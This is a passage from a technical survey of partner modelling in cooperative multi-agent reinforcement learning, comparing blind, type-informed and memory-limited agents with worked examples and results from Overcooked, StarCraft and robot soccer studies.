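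Recordings can still contradict the rest of the scene. The recorded partner may stand in the ego agent's own cell, or carry a soup from a pot that is still empty. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe filling in a missing input from either its marginal distribution, which ignores the other inputs, or its conditional distribution, which takes them into account. A recording from an unrelated episode is a draw from the marginal distribution. A conditional draw would show only partners that fit the visible kitchen, and would add no information about the real partner beyond what the kitchen already reveals. However, it requires a good model of what partners do in each situation.

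Zeroing is usually the better choice for an agent that trains blind. Recordings would work in principle, but the agent would first have to learn that the partner it sees is irrelevant, and if it learned this slowly, its low return would inflate the gap. Recordings are safer for an agent that has already trained.

### Trained blind or blinded afterwards

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an image classifier's accuracy on altered images can depend heavily on whether it was retrained on them. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information the task required remained in the other tenth of the pixels,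 and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

Training an agent without observations of its partner shows what return the task allows without them. Removing those observations from a trained agent at test time shows how much that particular agent relied on them, which can overstate or understate their value for the task. For example, an agent that has learned to wait until its partner steps away from the pot may wait forever if the partner vanishes from its inputs, although another routine might have earned just as much without looking. Conversely, an agent that always picks left in the matching game loses nothing when it is blinded, even though the game rewards watching the partner.

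Hooker and colleagues also point out that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. Similarly, if the blind agent earns as much reward as the sighted one, either the partner doesn't matter or information about the partner is still leaking in by another route, so the leak check has to come before any conclusion.

Retraining can also go wrong if the partners learn at the same time as the blind agent. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action, predict the others' actions and share a reward for correct predictions. Sighted agents saw the previous actions of their two neighbours. Blind agents observed nothing, not even their own past actions. The table gives average scores over 10 seeds, first with the agents' training partners and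 then with fixed, rule-following agents in two of the four places.

| Agent | With its training partners | With two fixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the sighted ones with their training partners because the whole group had settled on patterns of action so predictable that no agent needed to watch the others. Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting at a random point in each episode. Recurrent agents that could see learned to predict these partners, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. To measure what a given partner population requires, a researcher must therefore keep the partners fixed while the blind agent trains,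 because otherwise they adapt to it.

### The Overcooked experiments

Mon-Williams and colleagues come closest to making this kind of comparison in a kitchen environment. In their main experiment, the ego agent assigns jobs to partners of varying speed, which had to wait 1 to 9 steps between actions in training and 0 to 10 in the tests. They used five Overcooked layouts, none larger than 5 × 5 cells, and chose them because they reward working together.

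Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their main agent, a recurrent network trained with diverse partners, with three others: a feed-forward network, a recurrent network trained with a single partner, and a "non-influential" recurrent network that was paired with all the partners but could not choose their jobs. The main agent earned more reward than the feed-forward and single-partner agents, and its partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at.

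They ran their linear classifiers, or probes, on the memories of all three recurrent networks, with 46 partners in each layout. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. Later, accuracy was highest for the main agent, lower for the agent that had trained with one partner, and lowest for the non-influential agent.

The single-partner agent trained with only one partner, so it did not have to learn to tell partners apart, yet its memory held information about the speeds of partners it met later. A recurrent network probably picks up some of this information because a fast partner changes the network's inputs. The result is good evidence that a probe can find partner information that an agent did not need to acquire.

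The non-influential agent's low score is harder to interpret. Its partner changed jobs halfway through so that the agent could see it do both. Until then, the agent had no evidence about the partner's speed at the second job. This missing evidence, rather than the agent's lack of control, may explain some of the difference in probe accuracy.

All of these agents could see their partner. In a further experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues limited the ego agent's observations to its own cell, so it received only its position, the direction it was facing and any object it was holding. They also changed the partners, which only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The six test partners acted at random 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100% of the time. The recurrent agent trained with diverse partners made 9.43 soups per episode, the single-partner agent made 5.8, and the memoryless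 agent made 1.08.

The memoryless agent's result is weak evidence about partner modelling, because the agent also needs memory for other parts of the task. A cook that sees only its own cell and remembers nothing cannot keep track of how many onions it has put in the pot. The memoryless navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues reached their goal almost 0% of the time in houses with no partner.

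The difference of 3.63 soups between the other two agents doesn't show that the better one identified its partner. An agent that trained with diverse partners could have learned a single cautious routine that works tolerably with all of them, such as adding ingredients itself and checking the pot often. An agent with that routine would probably outscore one that had practised with only one partner. The paper reports no probe of the blind agents' memory, so its conclusion that they modelled their partners is based only on these returns.

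These agents were also not strictly partner-blind. The experiment was meant to test whether indirect evidence about the partner is enough, so it deliberately let the agents receive some. An agent that fails to move forward can infer that its partner is in the way, and one that tries to take soup from the pot and gets none learns something about how the cooking is going.

The paper's most important omission is an agent that can see its partner, tested with the same partners. The sighted agents in the earlier experiments are not a substitute, because their partners did both jobs and varied in speed. Without this comparison, how much seeing the partner helps in this task is unknown, since a sighted agent might have made 10 soups or 20.

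Wijmans and colleagues compared their blind navigators with a published agent that had a depth camera, and the apparent benefit of sight depended on the measure. The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts and the sighted agent in 94.0%. On a score that also accounts for path length, the sighted agent got 83.0 and the blind agents 62.9. This second difference can't be attributed to sight alone, because the sighted agent had also trained on a larger set of houses.

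It is also not entirely clear what the kitchen averages represent. The paper gives "10 random seeds per permutation" for the blind experiment. In the experiments with sighted agents, the test seeds varied only the starting state of an episode, and the agent for each layout was the best of five training runs. If "seeds" means the same thing here, 9.43 is an average over 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 episodes, which might come from only one trained agent per layout. The average could then be a very precise estimate for those agents but a poor guide to what another training run would produce.

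### Removing every observation

An experimenter can avoid most leaks by removing all of the agent's observations. An open-loop policy chooses actions from the time step alone, or from the time step and the agent's identity, so it amounts to a fixed script for the episode. Ellis and colleagues used such policies to examine the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, then the most popular benchmark for cooperative learning. Each agent controls one unit in a team that fights the game's built-in opponent. In the original version, every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places. If nothing else in a battle is random, some script must do as well as any policy that observes the battlefield.

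Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. On several maps, the open-loop MAPPO policies won as often as policies that saw everything the game normally shows. On others, they won less often but still did well. There were only four maps where neither algorithm learned a good open-loop policy. One of these is corridor, where six units have to block a narrow passage against twenty-four enemies.

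The failures are weaker evidence than the successes. On one map with 64 enemies, MAPPO learned nothing when given only the time step, but QMIX learned a good script, so MAPPO's failure was due to training. Training may also explain the failures on the remaining four maps.

If a script earns as much as the best full-history agent with the same fixed partners, then nothing the agent can observe during the episode, about the partner or the rest of the environment, raises its return. This shows more than removing only the partner from view could, because an agent that still sees pots and collisions can learn about its partner from them, and a script sees neither. The achievable gap must therefore be zero, though the total gap may still be positive, as in a single round of the matching game. The StarCraft result doesn't quite meet this standard for partners, because the teammates were learning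 scripts too and could become predictable to one another.

When a script does worse than a sighted agent, the experimenter can't tell whether the loss came from not observing the partner or from not observing something else, such as the position of the nearest enemy. The loss is therefore only an upper limit on the achievable gap. Hiding only the partner gives a loss that is easier to interpret, but this loss can be too small if the agent's other observations leak information about the partner. If every agent has trained well, the true value of observing the partner lies between the two losses.

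Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2, a later version of the StarCraft benchmark, with random teams and random starting positions. Their open-loop method learned no good policy on any of its maps. This result showed that agents now had to look at the battlefield, but not that they had to know anything about their teammates.

Tessera and colleagues tested the second point on SMAX, a faster version of the same battles. They measured whether a teammate's history helped predict an agent's next action beyond what the agent's own history predicted. It did on 6 of 9 original maps and on 2 of 3 maps in the new style, the same proportion, though three maps are very few. In Overcooked, it helped in 1 of 5 standard layouts and in 9 of 11 layouts from OvercookedV2, whose designers deliberately hid information from some of the cooks. These figures describe what trained policies did, and a teammate's history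 can help predict an agent's action without affecting return. Testing whether agents on the new maps get higher returns by observing their teammates would require hiding the teammates while leaving the enemies visible.

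## Agents that are told the partner's true type

A type-informed agent receives the partner's type as an extra input. An experimenter can describe a partner in several ways, and each description sets a different upper bound.

### What the agent can receive

The simplest description of a partner's type is a policy label, which identifies the partner on a fixed list. Some experimenters instead supply the partner's goal, or skill parameters such as the two cooking speeds in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments. Some go further and supply the partner's observations and actions during play.

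An observer can easily confuse a partner's goals with its skills. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may prefer this or may be unable to lift it. The paper describes each partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether the partner can pick up a plate, and uses 20 of them in a simulated apartment. A robot told only the partner's goal would still have to find out which jobs the partner could do.

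A label that identifies a partner's fixed policy also determines the partner's goal and skill, so the label is at least as useful to the agent as either one. The goal and the skill can't be ranked against each other this way, because neither determines the other.

In the matching game, four possible inputs give three different bounds. Every agent in this table also sees the partner's past picks, as the full-history agent does.

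| Extra input | Best expected return |
|---|---|
| Colour of the partner's hat | 8.38 |
| A record of the partner's past picks | 8.38 |
| The partner's type | 9.00 |
| The partner's pick in the current round | 10.00 |

An agent gains more from knowing the partner's current pick than from knowing its type, because a partner of type L still picks right one time in ten. No model of the partner could predict those exceptions. An experimenter who gives an agent the partner's actions should therefore check whether they include the one the partner is about to take.

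An informed agent may also see more of the environment than the agent it is compared with. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) tested two informed agents in a pursuit game, where two players must surround a moving prey. Both knew the teammate's behaviour and the task, but one saw the full state of the game and the other had a restricted view. The paper's own method had the same restricted view and had to infer the teammate and the task. The average reward was 90.19 for the informed agent with the full view, 84.44 for the informed agent with the restricted view and 82.72 for the method. The method scored 7.47 points below the agent with the full view, but 5.75 of these points came from the restricted view and only 1.72 from having to infer the teammate and the task. With 32 trials and standard deviations of about 12 points, the 1.72-point difference is well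 within the margin of error.

### Supplying part of the type

When a type has several attributes, the experimenter can supply them one at a time to see which of them matter. Suppose partners in the matching game differ in their usual side and their consistency, so that half pick their usual side with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6. An agent that knows both attributes earns 7.50 on average, and so does an agent that knows only the side, because it should pick that side in either case. An agent that knows only the consistency earns 6.84, the same as an agent that knows neither, because both should follow the majority of past picks.

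Attributes can also be worth more together than separately, as the company's cost and the rival bid were in Howard's bidding problem. Testing each attribute both alone and together with the others is therefore safer.

The pursuit game of Ribeiro and colleagues had versions in which only the task or only the teammate varied. In each, the informed agent with the restricted view can be compared with an agent that chose at random, at every step, among policies prepared for the different possibilities. With four possible tasks, the informed agent scored 88.03 and the random chooser 47.59, so not knowing the task lowered the score by about 40 points. With two possible teammates, they scored 86.97 and 81.34, so not knowing the teammate lowered it by about 6. The random chooser was wrong three quarters of the time with four tasks and half the time with two teammates, but dividing each loss by the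 share of wrong choices still gives 54 points for the task and 11 for the teammate. These losses probably exceed the value of the information, since a policy trained to cope with all the possibilities would do better than one that switches at random.

*RecBayes* made a similar separation in larger games, where teams gather food or chase prey. The team's strategy determined how its members chose a target, and the task determined the direction from which each member had to approach it. The informed agents knew both. The paper's method trained a recurrent classifier to recognise the team and task from the agent's own observations, and combined the policies prepared for each possibility according to the classifier's probabilities. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, where fewer is better. It covers the agents trained with a model-free algorithm, which learns without predicting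 what the environment will do next.

| Game and grid | Task varies: informed | Task varies: inferred | Team varies: informed | Team varies: inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 7.56 | 13.02 | 7.68 | 8.85 |
| Pursuit, 7 × 7 | 11.22 | 21.36 | 10.19 | 10.71 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 33.67 | 66.53 | 15.65 | 19.27 |
| Pursuit, 10 × 10 | 17.52 | 78.65 | 31.75 | 32.71 |

Having to infer the task added between 5 and 61 steps, while having to infer the team never added more than 4. The classifier recognised tasks more easily than teams, so a mistaken belief about the task must have done more damage than one about the team. Knowing the team probably helped little in these games, because having to infer it added so few steps even though teams took longer to recognise.

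The paper's summary scores hide most of this difference. They run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an original team member, and any loss from inference looks small on that scale. In the larger pursuit game, the random policy needed 458 steps, so the agents that finished in 17.52 and 78.65 steps scored 0.98 and 0.85.

In the same game with only the team varying, a version of *RecBayes* that used model-based learning finished in an average of 18.77 steps, fewer than the 20.17 and 31.75 that the two informed agents needed. This result must be due to chance or imperfect training, and the standard deviations, from 12 to 30 steps, are large enough that chance could easily explain it.

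### A label with no information in it

Adding a label also enlarges the network, which can change the result of training regardless of what the label contains. To separate this effect from the value of the information, the experimenter can train a control agent with a shuffled label, which has the same size as the true label and takes each value as often as the true label does, but is unrelated to the current partner. If the type-informed agent outscores the control by more than chance would explain, the label's content is responsible. If the control scores differently from an ordinary full-history agent, the extra input itself has helped or hindered training.

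The shuffled label should stay constant through an episode, as a true label would. The experimenter should also draw it at random from the partner population, independently of the current partner, because labels swapped between episodes can still reveal the partner's type. If every L episode in the matching game swaps labels with an R episode, every label is wrong, and an agent that learns to reverse them earns the full 9.00.

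The control agent must train with shuffled labels from the start, just as a partner-blind agent must train blind. In the matching game, an agent trained with true labels always picks the side shown on the label. If the experimenter shuffles the labels only during testing, this agent matches its partner half the time and earns 5.00. An agent trained with shuffled labels learns to ignore them and watch the partner, and can earn 8.38.

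### Hidden goals in three grid games

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for three games in which neither player can see the other's goal. Their informed agent received the partner's true goal, while their "no-other-model" agent received only its own goal and the positions of everything on the grid. Two more baselines also learned to predict the partner's next action. The paper's method, Self Other-Modeling, estimates the partner's goal by searching for the goal that would have made the agent's own policy act as the partner just did.

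In the coin game, an 8 × 8 grid holds four coins in each of three colours, and each player has a colour as its goal. After ten steps each, both players receive the same reward,

R = S² + P² − N²

where S, P and N are the numbers of coins that the pair has collected in the agent's own colour, the partner's colour and the remaining colour.

Suppose the pair has collected three coins in each player's colour and none in the remaining colour, for a reward of 18. One more coin in the partner's colour would add 7, and one in the remaining colour would subtract 1. An agent that can't tell which of these two colours is the partner's still gains 3 on average by picking up either, while an agent that knows gains 7 by choosing the partner's colour.

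The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. The informed agents collected as many coins in their partner's colour as in their own. The no-other-model agents collected mostly their own colour and equal numbers of the other two. The agents that predicted their partner's actions did no better at telling those two colours apart, although they predicted about half of the partner's moves correctly, compared with about a fifth for random guessing among the five actions.

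An agent can predict its partner's next move without knowing the partner's colour, since a step to the left may lead towards coins of several colours. This result is a reason for caution when using classifiers to read partner information from an agent's memory. An agent can predict its partner's behaviour fairly accurately and still lack the one fact that would earn it more reward, or fail to use it.

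The partner's colour was not especially hard to discover. Self Other-Modeling identified it in about 75% of episodes. When it succeeded, it usually did so within the first five steps, and its agents collected more coins in the partner's colour than in the remaining colour.

In the recipe game, two players compete to collect three particular items each. Their recipes overlap, and the grid holds too few items for both to succeed. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of its games against the agents without a goal estimate, which won about 15–20%. The informed agent beat Self Other-Modeling by a large margin, but the paper reports no games between the informed agent and the no-other-model agent, the two ends of the comparison. Win rates also depend on the opponent's skill, and both players kept learning as they played.

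In the door game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through it to a goal. Only the player at the switch needs to know the other's goal. Self Other-Modeling again did better than the baselines, but by less than in the other games. Raileanu and colleagues attribute this partly to the time it took to infer the goal, since an agent gains little from learning too late which door to open.

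The no-other-model agent sees the partner's position at every step and has a recurrent network, so it is a full-history agent without a dedicated module for modelling the partner, not a partner-blind agent. With perfect training, its shortfall from the informed agent would measure the inference gap, not the total gap. But Self Other-Modeling earned more reward using information that the no-other-model agent also had, so training was not perfect. The shortfall therefore includes both the reward lost because the agent had to infer the goal and the reward lost because it did not learn to infer it as well as possible. The experiment also had no shuffled-label control, and the partners learned during training, so agents of different kinds may have faced different partners.

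### Supplying what the partner sees

Papoudakis and colleagues avoided the problem of changing partners by preparing ten fixed partner policies for each of their three games. Their lower baseline, like that of Raileanu and colleagues, was not partner-blind.

In the game with coloured landmarks, the upper baseline learned its own hidden goal from the partner's observations. The other two games have a related problem, because the partner's observations cover areas that the ego agent cannot see. In level-based foraging, two agents gather food on a 20 × 20 grid, and some items are too heavy for one agent to lift alone. The ego agent sees only four cells in each direction, while its partner sees the entire grid. In the pursuit game, the ego agent is the prey and has a limited view, while the three predators see everything. The upper baseline's advantage over the lower baseline in these games therefore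 combines the value of knowing the partner with the value of seeing distant food, obstacles and pursuers.

Another of their baselines came closer to using a policy label. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the ten policies the partner was following, and gave its output to the ego agent's policy. This worked well only in the landmark game, where returns were nearly as high as with the paper's own method. Partners in that game used different messages for the same colour, so the classifier could tell their policies apart. In the other two games it could not, and returns were lower.

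Despite this failure, the partner's identity may have been valuable in the foraging and pursuit games. An agent given the true label might have earned much more, which would mean the identity was valuable but hard to discover. It might also have earned no more, which would mean the ten policies called for much the same response. The study didn't include such an agent, so its results fit either explanation.

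### Robot soccer with seven teams

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) used teammates that other people had built without this experiment in mind. In simulated soccer on half a field, the ego agent joined attackers from one of seven teams. Six teams had finished in the top eight at the 2013 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, and the seventh came from publicly released code. An attack succeeded if the attackers scored, and failed if the defenders captured the ball, the ball left that half of the field, or 50 seconds passed.

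For each team, the ego agent learned a separate policy from 100,000 practice attacks. In the tests, the informed agent used the policy for its actual team. Another agent used a single policy learned from the practice data of all seven teams. A third began without knowing its team and used the method that the paper introduces to choose among the seven policies as it played. After each action, it compared what happened with what each known team did in the most similar stored situation, lowered the probability of teams that fit badly, and then followed the policy for the most probable team.

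The conference paper gives few exact rates, but *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, reports more from the same experiment. The bandit in this table ignored how its teammates moved and chose among the seven policies by trial and error, using only goals as feedback.

| Strategy | Scoring rate, 2 attackers against 2 | Scoring rate, 4 attackers against 5 |
|---|---|---|
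| Team plays without the ego agent | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| One policy learned from all teams | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| Bandit, after 100 attacks | 0.377 | 0.341 |
| Bandit, after 10,000 (2 against 2) or 20,000 (4 against 5) attacks | 0.418 | 0.357 |

The informed agent's rates appear only in charts, whose scales end at 0.44 for the smaller game and 0.38 for the larger. Knowing the team therefore raised the rate by at most about 0.06 over the single policy in the smaller game and 0.03 in the larger. Having the ego agent on the field raised it by more, 0.19 and 0.06, so most of what the agent contributed was ordinary soccer skill that worked with any team.

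The online method quickly approached the informed agent's scoring rate. It ranked the correct team first in 90% of trials after five attacks, and in the larger game it was significantly ahead of the single policy from the third attack on. Barrett and Stone say it outperformed the bandit because every action provides some evidence about the team, while each attack provides only one noisy result, a goal or no goal. Beliefs carried over between attacks, so an episode, as defined earlier, is the whole series of attacks with one team. The inference gap was small over a series of 25 attacks.

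The single policy is a memory-limited agent, not a partner-blind one. Its inputs included each teammate's distance from the nearest opponent and how open the passing lane was, but it chose each action from the current situation alone, with no memory of how the team had behaved earlier. The difference in performance between it and the informed agent estimates how much knowing the team's identity helps an agent that can see its teammates but can't learn about them from past play.

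Picking one of the seven policies at random did worst among the strategies that put an ego agent on the field. An agent that picks this way resembles one trained with true labels and given shuffled labels at test time. Such an agent would make a poor lower baseline, because acting on a wrong guess about the team did worse than using one policy for every team.

### Charging the agent for advance knowledge

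A type-informed agent is told what an ordinary agent has to infer. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an episode of the landmark game in which an ordinary agent's colour was red, but only its partner could see this. The agent sent different messages and watched how the partner reacted. By step 7 it had wrongly concluded that it was blue and was walking towards the blue landmark. It turned towards the red one only after the tenth exchange. The reward at each step was lower the further the agents were from their landmarks, so the detour reduced the return. An informed agent would have started in the right direction. Its return therefore overstates, by the amount of the inference gap, what any ordinary agent could achieve.

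A method from research on decisions under uncertainty can tighten bounds of this kind. In *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) give a decision maker more information than it could really have, and penalise it for using the extra information. In a tutorial with the same title, Brown and Smith (2022) explain how to choose the penalty.

The penalty must satisfy one condition: a policy that uses only legitimate information must pay nothing on average, or less than nothing. The informed agent could always follow the best ordinary policy, which would cost it nothing on average, so its best return after the penalty cannot be lower than V_full. If C(π) is the total penalty that a policy π pays and R(π) is its return, then

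V_full ≤ max E[R(π) − C(π)]

where the maximum is over all policies that may use the type. With no penalty, the right-hand side is V_type.

To build a penalty, the experimenter chooses a quantity w_t for each step, such as the reward, and charges the agent

c_t = w_t − E[w_t | h_t]

where h_t is what an ordinary agent would know at that step. The expectation is for the same action, but without the extra knowledge. An ordinary agent is sometimes lucky and sometimes unlucky, so its charges average out to zero. An informed agent that exploits its knowledge does better than h_t would predict, and pays for the difference.

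In the matching game, let w_t be the reward in round t. Suppose a partner of type L happens to pick right in round 1. An ordinary agent would then expect a match with probability 0.82 if it picks right and 0.18 if it picks left. The informed agent has been told the partner's type, so it expects a match with probability 0.1 if it picks right and 0.9 if it picks left. Picking left gives an expected reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, which leaves 0.18. Picking right gives an expected reward of only 0.1, but the penalty is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72, and subtracting it raises the total to 0.82. The informed agent therefore does better to pick right, as an ordinary agent would. Over ten rounds, the best penalised return is 8.38, which equals V_full.

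A penalty based on immediate reward does not always lower the bound. Suppose an agent must put a plate on the left or right counter before it can see which way its partner will turn, and receives a reward of 1 if the partner finds the plate. An ordinary agent receives 0.5 on average and an informed one receives 1. The informed agent benefits from its knowledge when it places the plate, but the reward arrives only after the partner has turned, when an ordinary agent would know the outcome too. The penalty is therefore zero, and the bound stays at 1.

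The ideal penalty covers such cases by including future rewards. It sets w_t to the reward at step t plus the best expected return from then on that an agent with only legitimate information can achieve. In the plate example, a correctly placed plate has a future value of 1, but its expected value when the agent puts it down is 0.5, so the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the informed agent's return and the bound drops to the correct 0.5. Brown and Smith prove that this penalty makes the bound exact in every problem. However, computing it requires the best ordinary agent's expected returns, and an experimenter who had those would not need a bound, so researchers use an approximation. The bound is valid with any approximation, but a poor one may leave the bound loose.

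Brown and Smith show how much a penalty can help in a stock-ordering problem small enough to solve exactly. A firm orders goods over five periods and pays for ordering, storage and unmet demand. In the relaxed version, the firm knows all future demand. The firm is minimising cost, so the bounds lie below the true optimum. The simple penalty charges only for the benefit of foresight within each period.

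| Ordering costs and demand | Lowest average cost | Bound without penalty | Bound with simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant costs, less variable demand | 293.94 | 248.00 | 292.58 |
| Constant costs, more variable demand | 607.14 | 248.00 | 599.85 |
| Changing costs, less variable demand | 752.45 | 705.00 | 752.42 |
| Changing costs, more variable demand | 1,092.10 | 705.00 | 1,068.53 |

A type-informed agent's best return is the same whether the partner's type is obvious within a second or takes the whole episode to discover. Similarly, in an inventory problem, more variable demand roughly doubles the lowest cost when ordering costs are constant, but the bound without a penalty stays at 248.00, because a firm that knows future demand can plan for the variation.

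Telling an agent the partner's type is a milder relaxation than telling it the partner's future actions. The type determines how likely each action is, but not which one the partner will take. Brown and Smith call this an imperfect relaxation, and prove that with the same penalty, revealing less never gives a looser bound. In the matching game, an agent that knew all ten picks in advance would earn 10.00, and one that knows only the type earns 9.00.

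Later work applied the method to problems closer to partner modelling. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2019), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to decisions where part of the state is hidden, as a partner's type is. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) applies it to bandit problems, where an agent must try an option to learn its reward. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) extends it to two-player contests. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses it in reinforcement learning and again warns that foresight without a penalty can give quite loose bounds.

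In a partner-modelling experiment, the main benefit of the penalised bound would be to separate the reward an agent loses while finding out its partner's type from the reward it loses through poor training. Suppose a trained full-history agent earns 7.50 in the matching game, 1.50 less than the type-informed agent. That gap alone doesn't show whether a better learner could have earned more. The penalised bound of 8.38 shows that 0.62 of the gap was unavoidable and the remaining 0.88 came from poor training.

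To calculate the penalty, the experimenter needs the probability of each type given what an ordinary agent has observed. This is feasible when the experimenter built the partners and knows how likely each one is to take any given action. It is much harder with soccer teams written by other people. The experimenter must also solve the penalised problem exactly, or at least bound its value from above. An agent that is only trained on the penalised reward may fall short of the best possible return, so its score is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on V_full.

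## Agents with limited memory

Comparing blind, full-history and type-informed agents shows how much return depends on the partner, but not how much of the past an agent must remember to achieve that return. In the matching game, an agent that remembered only one partner pick gained 2.88 of the 3.38 points available from a complete record. To find out whether a larger task also requires so little memory, the experimenter trains agents with different memory limits and compares their returns.

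### Four ways to cap memory

The strictest memory limit is a feed-forward network, which can act only on the current observation. How much information the agent loses depends on what each observation shows. In the matching game, a feed-forward agent earns 7.88 if each observation shows the partner's latest pick, but would earn the full 8.38 if each observation showed a running tally of all the picks. Tessera and colleagues mention a similar case in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, which tested agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Each observation listed the entire discard pile, so agents didn't have to remember which cards had been discarded.

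A window gives the agent its last k observations, often stacked into one large input, and removes everything older. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the last m steps always reveal the hidden part of the state, so a window of m steps is enough. Recent steps often don't fully reveal a partner's type. In the matching game, no number of picks makes the type certain. If the window includes the agent's own actions, the agent can also retain information from observations older than the last k, because an action can record something that is about to drop out of the window.

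A small recurrent state limits how much the agent can store, but not how old the information can be. For example, an agent in the matching game could have four internal states (strongly left, weakly left, weakly right and strongly right). It starts in one of the two weak states, moves one state towards the side of each pick it sees, and picks the side it currently leans to. This agent earns 8.34, while an agent with a window of two picks, which also distinguishes four situations, earns 7.88. But the number of units in a neural network is a poor measure of storage, because each unit holds a number that could encode many facts. Removing units also makes the network worse at everything else it has to compute.

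Periodic resets clear the agent's recurrent state every n steps. The network stays the same size, but the agent's memory varies, growing from nothing just after a reset to at most n steps just before the next one. Resetting at every step produces a memoryless agent with the same network as the full-history agent, whereas a feed-forward agent would have a different architecture.

| Cap | What the agent loses | Version in the matching game | Return |
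|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | Everything before the current observation | Sees the latest pick | 7.88 |
| Window | Everything older than k steps | Sees the latest two picks | 7.88 |
| Small recurrent state | Detail, whatever its age | Has four internal states | 8.34 |
| Periodic reset | Everything before the last reset | Clears its memory after five rounds | 8.18 |

The agent with resets sometimes remembers five picks, yet it earns less than the 8.28 of an agent that always remembers the latest three. "The smallest memory the task requires" is therefore undefined until the experimenter specifies the kind of cap. As with blindness, the agent should train under the cap from the start.

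### Notes left in the world

An agent with little memory can store information outside itself. *The act of remembering* (2020) traces this idea in reinforcement learning to 1993, when Littman discussed a hypothetical agent that could learn to control an external binary memory. In a kitchen, a cook that has found its partner to be slow could record this by leaving a plate on the left side of a counter, and later act on the plate without remembering why it is there.

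In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page, and anyone who sees the folded corner knows that the page was once flat. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one earlier observation can be dropped without losing any information about the next observation.

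They also trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path on the ground, using 30 random initialisations for each condition. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward with the shortest path visible than an agent with 64 weights did without it. Capacity here means the number of weights, not how far back the agent remembers. A shortest path painted by the experimenter also shows the way to the goal, so it is useful even to an agent with nothing to remember. In a further experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to note-taking. The agents received no reward for leaving a trail, so a kitchen agent might also come to rely on traces of its own work without any special training.

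An experimenter can check for such notes by training a classifier to predict the partner's type from single frames of the capped agent's episodes. If the classifier succeeds on frames from late in the episode, the kitchen holds information about the partner. The partner may have left some of this information, since a slow partner leaves pots half full, but the capped agent can use it whatever its source. The agent's return then shows how much internal memory the task requires when the rest of the information is stored in the kitchen.

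### Plotting return against memory

The experimenter can test agents with different memory caps, plot return against cap size, and find the smallest memory that gives a return within a chosen margin of the full-history agent's. These are the best returns for each window size in the matching game.

| Partner picks remembered | Best return | Shortfall from full history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.38 |
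| 1 or 2 | 7.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 4 | 8.28 | 0.09 |
| 5 or 6 | 8.36 | 0.02 |
| 7 or 8 | 8.37 | less than 0.01 |
| 9 | 8.38 | 0 |

The smallest sufficient window is one pick with a margin of 0.60, three with 0.10, and five with 0.05. The experimenter should choose the margin before seeing the curve, and make it larger than the chance differences between training runs. Because the curve has flat stretches, an experimenter who tried only windows of one and two picks would see no improvement and might stop there, so it is safer to include some much larger windows.

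*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) defines a policy's memory length as the distance between an action and the oldest observation on which the action depends. By this definition, the best policy in the matching game has a memory length of nine picks, because remembering even the first pick slightly improves the final guess. The memory length needed to come within a small margin of the best return is more informative, since three picks are enough to get almost all of that return. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) similarly proves that, for a class of tasks with sufficiently informative observations, the memory a policy needs to come within ε of the best return grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

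Outside such classes there is no guarantee. *The act of remembering* cites a 1994 result that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with a full history. In practice the gap is often much smaller. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) reports that the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one in 60% of its test problems.

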